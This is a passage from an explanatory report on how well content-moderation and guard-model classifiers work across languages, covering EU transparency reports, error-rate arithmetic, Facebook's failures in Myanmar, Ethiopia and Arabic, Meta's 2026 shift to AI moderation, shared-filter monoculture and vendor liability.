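Snapchat said it used countries as a stand-in for languages because it generally doesn't track the language of posts, and can't for some types of content. Countries are a poor substitute because many posts in a country may be in different languages. Belgium has three official languages, and a figure for Germany combines posts in German with posts in Turkish and Arabic. If a filter works well in German and badly in Turkish, the German figure will look almost perfect.

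Even a complete language table would omit many people. The template has no place for Arabic because it is not an official EU language. Yet in the eleven-language test, PolyGuard missed more implicit hate in Arabic than in most of the other languages. The template also has no place for dialects or messages that mix languages.

### Why an accuracy of 1.00 says so little

Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. Both figures can be correct when violations are rare. Suppose 4,000 of a million posts break the rules. With Facebook's recall and its precision of 0.96, the classifier would catch 2,080 of them, miss 1,920 and wrongly flag about 87 harmless posts. Its accuracy would be about 99.8%, which rounds to 1.00. A classifier that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.6%, which also rounds to 1.00.

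Violations can be even rarer. They made up 0.10% to 0.15% of YouTube views worldwide in the first half of 2025, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

A company can also make the same mistakes look common or rare by choosing what to divide them by. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, about one in ten removals was a mistake, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were removed by mistake. Google reversed fewer than 0.05% of all its automated moderation actions on Google Shopping, but 71% of those for which it finished reviewing an appeal.

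### What the three figures imply about the test data

Accuracy, precision and recall together reveal roughly what share of the tested items broke the rules, provided all three come from the same items. Call that share p. Missed violations make up p × (1 − recall) of all items, and false flags make up p × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Accuracy is one minus the sum of the two, so

$$p = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{(1-\text{recall}) + \text{recall} \times \dfrac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}}$$

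The first three columns of figures come from Trujillo and colleagues, some rounded here. The last column shows the formula's results for the unrounded values, with a range where the platform's own rounding affects the result.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
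| YouTube, users' content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

The platforms evidently tested their systems on different kinds of material. Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on something close to ordinary traffic, while TikTok's would be consistent with a test almost entirely on posts that its systems or users had already flagged. If TikTok did test on such posts, its recall of 0.94 excludes the violations that nobody noticed, and Facebook's 0.52 may look worse only because Facebook searched more widely. Ranking the platforms by recall could then penalise the one with the most demanding test.

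Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of items. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy can't be lower than about 0.89, but Snapchat reported 0.84. It may have averaged figures from several countries or systems, or made an error. According to Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), the company released this second version on April 1, 2026, about five weeks after the first. Trujillo and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

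YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is the strangest figure in the audit. Taken literally, it means that out of a million items, about 10,800 broke the rules and automated systems caught 16 of them. But Google's previous report said that automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content YouTube reviews and acts on. Both statements could be true if the recall counts only a narrow group of cases, such as videos removed without human review. Without a definition of recall, a reader can't tell whether YouTube's filter misses almost everything or the figure measures something else.

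### Facebook's error rates in 24 languages

Before the template, Facebook used a different measure. For each language, it published the share of automatic removals that it later reversed. The table shows eight of the 24 languages in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025. The reviewers worked on both Facebook and Instagram.

| Language | Automatic removals later reversed | Reviewers |
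|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Romanian | 6.0% | 84 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

The rate in Maltese is about four times the rate in Slovenian, but the filter may not be four times as unreliable. Meta warns that some reversals don't correct an error and that some errors are never reversed. Italians may contest removals more often than Slovenians do. The report also doesn't give the number of removals for each language, so readers can't tell how much of the Maltese figure is due to chance.

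The Irish figure is also hard to interpret because Meta listed no Irish-speaking reviewers. A low reversal rate could mean that the filter made few mistakes or that nobody could recognise them. Meta had about 4,600 reviewers for posts that need no language skills to review, such as nude images.

The overall reversal rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1%, lower than the Facebook rate in any of the 24 official languages. The two figures cover different material, since the language table includes only ordinary Facebook posts. Still, a reader who saw only the overall figure would have underestimated the rate of mistakes on Facebook in every official language.

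Reversals also don't measure missed harm. The new template improves on this by requiring recall, which would show if the filter catches very little harm in a particular language.

### Who decides what counts as an error

To calculate precision or recall in Maltese, someone has to decide which Maltese posts break the rules. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that none of the same eight platforms had moderators for all 24 languages in the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish, but only three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese.

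The centre's shorter paper, *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), reports that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no moderators who spoke Danish. TikTok had 11, down from 27 in 2023, while Snapchat had 56 after adding 41. These counts are only a rough guide to quality, since platforms can use translation tools or hire outside labellers. But an accuracy figure for a language with one moderator may depend on that person's judgement, and the template doesn't let readers check it against anyone else's.

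Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that, starting with the next reports, AI tools would help measure how common violating content is. If those tools misread the same slang that the filter misreads, both the estimated amount of harm and the number of recorded misses will be too low.

### Checking the reports against other records

Platforms also submit a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' reports, looking at actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. Facebook's totals were close, with 172 million actions in the report and 184 million in the database. YouTube reported 30 million actions on users' content, but the database contained 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million and had submitted 150,000.

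The sources also disagree about automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark any decisions in the database as fully automated. X reported making nearly all of its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. These discrepancies suggest that some companies haven't settled what they are counting, though they don't directly test the accuracy figures.

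LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, X and Google published new reports in August 2026, according to the European Commission's list. The audit covers only the first round, so these companies may have corrected some of the faults since then. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each report before publication. Such a check could catch a country code in a language column or an impossible set of figures like Snapchat's, but not a test set that left out most of the undetected harm.

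### What guard-model vendors publish

Vendors of guard models have no template to follow, and their documents answer different questions.

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, one of the more useful model cards, gives an F1 score and a false-positive rate for each supported language, measured on Meta's own test set. Deployers can compare languages, but they can't inspect the test messages or ask who labelled them. The card also lists the languages Meta claims to support. Bangla isn't among them, and Llama Guard 3 missed more than half of the unsafe Bangla prompts in the test described earlier.

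PolyGuard supports 17 languages, and its developers also built PolyGuardPrompts, a test set that other vendors now use. Because the test set is largely translated, good scores on it are weak evidence that a classifier can detect insults originally written in Thai or Arabic.

Qwen3Guard's developers advertise support for 119 languages and dialects. A result on PolyGuardPrompts can cover at most 17 of them, so a deployer whose users speak one of the other hundred or so needs separate evidence for that language, not an average over the tested ones.

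The multilingual test in OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard measures the model's answers in ordinary chat, not how well it classifies messages under a policy. A deployer could easily mistake it for a classification test and miss a drop like the one the larger gpt-oss-safeguard had in the African-language test.

OpenAI announced in 2024 that a new model for its commercial moderation service had scored 42% better than the previous model on an internal test of 40 languages. If the old model caught very little in a language, the new one could be several times better and still miss most threats.

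Some vendors publish miss rates by language, which is how HaloGuard 2.0's weakness in Hindi became known. A vendor that published only the average would have looked better, so deployers should not treat a disclosed gap as worse than an undisclosed one.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal requirement to report accuracy by group. Providers of high-risk AI systems must document accuracy both overall and for the specific people or groups the system is intended to be used on. Where appropriate, their instructions to deployers must include performance for those groups. The training and test data must also suit the place and setting where the provider expects the system to be used.

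Deployers would get answers to many of their questions under these rules, but the rules probably don't apply to most safety classifiers. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, exam monitoring and parts of law enforcement, but not content moderation in general. A filter on a public chatbot or a news site's comments would normally not count as high-risk.

The same model could need accuracy figures by group in one product and not in another, depending on its intended use. If an employer used a harassment classifier on staff messages to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, the system could count as high-risk and so need those figures, because the list of high-risk uses covers that kind of monitoring.

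The rules have not yet taken effect, even for the systems they cover. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

### A minimum table for deployers to request

Until a law requires more, deployers can ask for subgroup figures before they buy a classifier. The table below is an invented example of what a vendor might give a Kenyan chat app. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

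| | English | Swahili | Swahili mixed with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the messages | American news comments, 2025 | The same comments, translated | Kenyan forum posts, 2026 |
| Who labelled them | Three Americans | Nobody; English labels reused | Three people from Nairobi |
| Harmful messages tested | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| Missed at a threshold of 0.5 | 10% (7–15%) | 25% (20–31%) | 45% (33–58%) |
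| Harmless messages tested | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2.0% (1.6–2.4%) | 3.0% (2.6–3.5%) | 6.0% (4.7–7.6%) |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Truly harmful among messages scored about 0.8 | 78% | 60% | 40% |

The app's staff could learn a lot from this before labelling anything. The miss rate for mixed messages is uncertain, but even the bottom of its range is more than twice the top of the English range. The lower AUC suggests that a new threshold would solve only part of the problem. The Swahili results are less reliable than the sample of 200 harmful messages suggests, because translated comments contain few of the insults that Kenyans use.

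The table leaves out accuracy and precision because both depend on how common harmful messages are. The staff can calculate precision from their own base rate. If 1% of the app's messages are harmful, about 31% of flagged English messages and about 8% of flagged mixed messages would be harmful.

The vendor should also state which model version it tested and which groups the tests left out. If the app has many users who write in Somali, a column marked "not tested" is more useful than an average that doesn't include them.

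## Who bears the errors when a vendor's filter is reused

If the staff of the Kenyan chat app buy a filter whose figures look bad, their users will lose harmless messages or receive threats the filter missed. The staff can turn the filter down, but the users have no say in the choice, and most of them will never learn which filter the app runs.

### The chain from vendor to user

| | What they decide | Mistakes they can see | What they can correct | What a mistake costs them |
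|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, and usually a default threshold | Those on its own test set, plus any that customers report | The model | Little, unless customers leave |
| Deployer | Which filter, what threshold, what happens after a flag | Flags that moderators review or users appeal | The threshold and single decisions | Moderators' time, lost users, sometimes a fine |
| Writer of a harmless message | Nothing | A block, if the service announces it | Their own case, by appealing | Speech, an account or income |
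| Target of a missed threat | Nothing | The threat itself | Their own case, by reporting it | Abuse, fear or violence |

The forum software Discourse has a plugin that sends posts to Perspective for scoring. Jigsaw supplies the scores, and the plugin comes with default thresholds that each forum's administrators can change. Discourse's guide suggests that administrators try an online demo, and warns that at the default thresholds the standard model flags an affectionate message containing a swear word. One user who wanted the plugin for Portuguese tested it and reported that it worked perfectly. A few trial sentences can show that a filter does nothing in Portuguese, but not that it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts.

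The harm from over-flagging adds up. One deleted comment is a nuisance, but many platforms count strikes, and someone who collects enough of them can lose reach, then the account, along with the customers or readers they had there. A single failure to flag can do far more harm. A missed threat may come before an attack, and a chatbot user who hints at suicide may get an ordinary reply because the classifier missed the hint.

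The deployer notices over-flagging sooner than missed threats, because its moderators have to review flags and answer appeals. A missed threat costs it nothing unless someone reports it or a journalist writes about it. A deployer can therefore save money by raising the threshold in languages where it has few moderators, but the filter then misses more of the abuse aimed at people in those languages.

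### Myanmar, Ethiopia, and Israel and Palestine

The best-documented cases come from Facebook, where Meta both built and ran the classifiers. They show who was harmed when a company knew too little about a language. They aren't evidence about reuse, because no outside vendor separated the people who could retrain the model from the people who handled complaints.

#### Myanmar

In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled an army campaign in Myanmar. Hate campaigns against them had spread on Facebook. The company later commissioned an assessment from the non-profit consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which interviewed 60 people in the country. Writing for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted BSR's main conclusion that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people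 from using the platform to incite violence.

Most people in Myanmar typed Burmese in Zawgyi, an encoding that conflicts with Unicode, the international standard. The same insult could reach a classifier as two different strings of characters, and Warofka names the lack of a single standard as one reason automatic detection was hard. Facebook was also short of reviewers. By November 2018 it had hired 99 who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages.

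Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. It had found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017. The 63% doesn't measure sensitivity, because it leaves out every hateful post that neither Facebook nor a user noticed. Later monitoring suggests there were still many hateful posts. About a decade after the campaigns against the Rohingya, Human Rights Myanmar followed Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year and found 612 posts that states may or must restrict under international law.

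Neighbouring countries had similar shortages. In Sri Lanka, where anti-Muslim riots killed three people in 2018, Facebook had two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. APC is a campaign network and blames Meta for much of the violence. It is very hard to establish how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook, but the staffing figure comes from a consultancy that Meta had hired.

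#### Ethiopia

In 2023 Amnesty International similarly concluded that Meta had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans during the war in Ethiopia that began in 2020, partly because it moderated too little in the country's languages. In November 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, after Facebook posts named him and accused him of supporting the rebels. A better classifier might have caught the posts earlier, but his son says that he reported them and that Facebook did not act in time.

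#### Arabic and Hebrew

BSR's second assessment covered May 2021, when fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content relative to the number of speakers, and left up more rule-breaking Hebrew content. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting.

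The Arabic classifier probably did worse on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. According to the assessment quoted in The Intercept (2022), the dialect is less common, and the training labels came from reviewers who made mistakes because they lacked knowledge of the language and culture. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who didn't speak the dialect, so human review would not reliably have caught the classifier's errors.

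Facebook mistakenly hid #AlAqsa from search after a contractor's employee took terms from a US Treasury list and added the hashtag to those Facebook hid. The Treasury list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, but people were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

Wrongful removals had lasting effects because each one could add a strike to the user's account. Meta lifted the strike if the user appealed and won, but false strikes stayed if the user never appealed. Meta also didn't tell users when it showed their posts to fewer people, so they couldn't contest it. Meta had no metric for missed harm.

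BSR cautions that a higher removal rate in Arabic could not by itself prove bias, because nobody knew how much content in each language broke the rules. The evidence for wrongful removals came from individual cases and interviews as well as data. According to Sissons (2022), in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Meta committed to ten of BSR's 21 recommendations, accepted four in part, said it would study six and rejected one.

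### Meta's 2026 move from reviewers to AI

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies and more on AI systems. Meta (2026) says these systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams. People would still handle reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts Meta had disabled.

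The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relays a Financial Times report that language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, makes a different claim because it refers to staff rather than requests. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, so for a while even Meta depended on another company's model.

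In November several Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's new AI moderation systems remove legitimate posts and struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English. The newspaper also reported that some moderation teams had lost half or two thirds of their people (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average while finding 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

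Both accounts can be true. In this invented example, people make mistakes in 10% of decisions in every language.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 900,000 | 90,000 (10%) | 72,000 (8%) |
| Small languages | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 15,000 (15%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 |

The filter makes 13% fewer errors overall but 50% more in the small languages. An employee who works on those languages would see its performance get much worse.

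Both accounts could also be true without any such gap. If Meta used to send Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't speak the dialect, an AI system could outperform those reviewers and still do badly. The Decoder reports that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions, so they may have picked up some of the same errors. Even with a lower error rate, the AI could make more mistakes in total if it checks far more posts than people did. With fewer staff, each mistake may also take longer to undo.

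None of this shows that the employees are right about the cause. They are a small, anonymous group, and people who handle complaints see failures more often than successes. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of that increase may come from more people knowing to report takedowns to the group.

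Error rates by language would settle much of the argument, and Meta has or could produce them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision as a global average, about 91% on Facebook in the first half of 2026. When Meta announced the change, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked it to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also see a possible benefit for low-resource languages. That is reasonable, since a language with two reviewers has little moderation to lose. In October the Board began research for industry guidance on language models in moderation, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

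### When many services use one filter

When one site blocks a person's harmless joke, they can usually post it on another, unless the other sites run the same filter.

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for this situation, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each decision-maker alone. The result concerns employers or lenders who choose among the same applicants. Websites don't compete for comments in that way, so the more relevant worry is that a filter will misjudge the same person's comments on every site that uses it.

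Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation and measure it with a ratio. For k services,

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom all } k \text{ services fail}}{\text{failure rate}_1 \times \dots \times \text{failure rate}_k}$$

The denominator is the share of people every service would fail if the services' errors were independent. An H of 1 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

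Suppose 10,000 people each post one harmless message on three services, and each service wrongly blocks 5% of them. If the errors were independent, all three services would block about one person (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

| | Blocked on all three | Blocked at least once | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated filters | 1 | 1,426 | 1 |
| Different filters with the same dialect problem | 33 | 1,215 | 26 |
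| One shared filter, same message and threshold | 500 | 500 | 400 |

In the middle row, 1,000 of the people write in a dialect, and each filter blocks 32% of them but only 2% of everyone else. The filters are otherwise unrelated. About 33 people would be blocked by every filter, and essentially all of them would be dialect speakers. So a deployer that picks a different vendor from its competitors doesn't help these users much if all the vendors trained on similar labels.

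The number of wrongful blocks is 1,500 in every row, but a shared filter concentrates them on fewer people. Whether that is worse depends on how the harm grows with each block. For most people, being blocked once is a small annoyance, while having no forum left is a serious loss, so there is a good case for preferring the first row. The 400 is an upper bound because people write different things on different sites and sites choose different thresholds. H is also hard to use for comparing systems with different error rates, since a shared filter that failed the same 1% of people on three services would have an H of 10,000.

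In experiments on three datasets for testing algorithmic fairness, Bommasani and colleagues found that models with the same training data reliably failed the same people more often than chance would predict. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. Errors overlapped more when developers trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged pretrained model than when they retrained the whole model. LionGuard 2 uses the first design. If many local classifiers were built this way on one multilingual model, they might share more mistakes than people would expect from separate products.

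Perspective was used on language models as well as comment sections. Jigsaw's engineering manager told Tech Brew (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to check their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ+ writing, which leaves the models worse at understanding it. Researchers then used Perspective to grade some of those models, and they could not tell from the grades what the filter had removed. A guard model built on such a language model could misread writing from the same groups that Perspective over-flagged, even if it comes from another vendor.

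A serious reply to the worry about monoculture doesn't apply to content filters. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, because a rejected runner-up at one firm can be the top remaining candidate at the next. But they concede that this reply fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Content filters work that way, since a site can publish every comment it receives and blocking one person's comment doesn't free a place for another.

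They also point out that discrimination is easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in ninety, which applies better to shared filters. When Dixon and colleagues reduced the identity-word problem in a toxicity classifier, a single improved model could in principle have helped every site that used it. But a fault in a shared model also reaches every site. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. Sharing also helps abusers, because a spelling that gets past the filter on one site gets past it on all of them.

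### When a vendor changes or withdraws the tool

Deployers who use a vendor's filter also depend on the vendor's later decisions. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a team that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer labelled toxic. A forum with a fixed threshold could have lost a large share of its flags overnight, even if its users had not changed.

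Deployers that still use Perspective have to replace it before it shuts down on December 31. Jigsaw's *Perspective API* notice mentions other tools that Perspective inspired. On its forum, Discourse has been contacting affected customers and advises switching to a general-purpose language model with instructions for each community. One user had tried that with an older Gemini model, found it not good enough, and had no other toxicity tool.

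A new filter needs a new threshold, which is easiest to find while the old filter is still running. Staff can send the same few thousand messages through both filters, set the new threshold to flag a similar share, and have people read the messages on which the filters disagree. This preserves the old filter's workload but may not preserve its accuracy, so a labelled local sample is still better. After December 31, nobody can get scores from the old filter. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million public texts, which researchers can use as a baseline, but a forum can't use them to learn how its own posts would have scored.

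They found no existing replacement with both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. A company can hand over a tool instead of shutting it down, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

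The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a way to correct individual mistakes. A platform that removes a post has to tell the writer why, and whether it used automation. The writer can then complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's answer, so it can't leave appeals entirely to the AI that made the mistake. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. If the complaint fails, the user can go to a certified outside dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

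According to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users have contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms overturned about 30% of them, nearly 50 million. The outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes with large platforms, about one for every 90,000 internal complaints, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved.

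Neither percentage is an error rate, for the same reasons that Facebook's reversal figures aren't. Users who never contest a wrong decision also keep their strikes, as Palestinian users did in 2021. People who can't follow the complaint form or fear drawing attention to their account are less likely to appeal. A correction can also come too late to help much, such as when a journalist gets a post about an airstrike back after three weeks.

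The right to complain covers online platforms, which spread users' posts to the public. It doesn't cover private messages, most comment sections under news articles, or platforms run by small companies, so many of the services that rent a filter because they can't build one are exempt. The right also doesn't help users in Kenya.

### Contracts and liability

The Act puts all of these duties on the platform, not on the company that sold it the filter. Contracts also tend to leave responsibility with the platform. Meta licenses Llama Guard 3 "as is", without warranties, and cloud companies commonly limit what they owe a customer to the fees of the past year or less. For a free tool such as Perspective, such a limit would be zero. NVIDIA tells deployers of its guard model to audit it for their own populations, which is sound advice but leaves them with the cost of testing. Users never sign these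 contracts, so they have no claim under them.

Since May 2025, American hospitals and insurers that take federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the patient-care decision tools they use take race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. In October 2025, a federal court struck down other parts of the same regulation, on gender identity. The duty leaves a gap for text classifiers, which can penalise a dialect without having race as an input. Compliance also depends on information from vendors, and hospitals will have less of it if the health department goes through with its proposal to stop requiring developers to disclose how they tested their tools.

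The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more of the liability on the vendor. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and its definition of a product includes software, even when it runs in the cloud. A person who suffers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost data can claim compensation from the manufacturer, including the maker of a defective component. A contract can't exclude that claim, and the manufacturer can't avoid liability just because a third party, such as the person who wrote a threat, also contributed to the harm.

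People harmed by content the filter missed could, in principle, use these rules. They would have to prove that the filter was defective and that the defect caused their injury, although courts can sometimes presume either one. No court has yet decided whether missing a threat in a language on the vendor's list makes a filter defective. People whose harmless posts the filter removed get almost nothing from the directive. It doesn't cover lost speech or purely financial harm, such as the month of sales a shop owner loses when her page is suspended.

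### Vendors or deployers

The argument for putting more duties on vendors is that only they know what data the model was trained on and who labelled it, and only they can retrain a closed model. Testing also takes less work if one company does it for everyone. If 200 deployers each ran the 400,000-message test of ten languages described earlier, they would label 80 million messages in total.

Another reason not to rely on buyers alone is that publishing bad figures evidently doesn't make every customer switch. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations were still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model, though some may have had good local results.

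Deployers are better placed than vendors to set the threshold. The right threshold depends on the base rate, on what happens after a flag and on how many moderators can read the queue, and a vendor knows none of these. Deployers also have the messages the filter will screen. A vendor's Swahili test may use news comments from Tanzania, which may be a poor guide to how the filter performs on messages from teenagers in Nairobi. And if the vendor were held responsible for every error, a platform could set the threshold carelessly and blame the vendor.

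Even a small forum can label enough harmless local messages to set its threshold, but checking how well the model ranks threats in Swahili takes far more work, and only retraining can fix a poor ranking. The vendor should therefore have to test ranking in every language it advertises. It should also have to keep old versions available for a while and warn customers before it changes or closes the service. The deployer should have to set and check its own threshold, hear appeals and report confirmed mistakes to the vendor. Deployers whose users speak the same language could share one labelled sample.

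Stricter duties could make vendors drop small languages or close free tools, and speakers of those languages might then have no protection. Hebrew speakers had none in 2021. A rule that lets vendors offer untested languages if they label them as untested would avoid most of this, because deployers would know to start with human review instead of automatic deletion. Such a rule would be harder to write for open models, because a company that releases the weights often doesn't know who runs them, and someone else may have retrained the copy that made the mistake.
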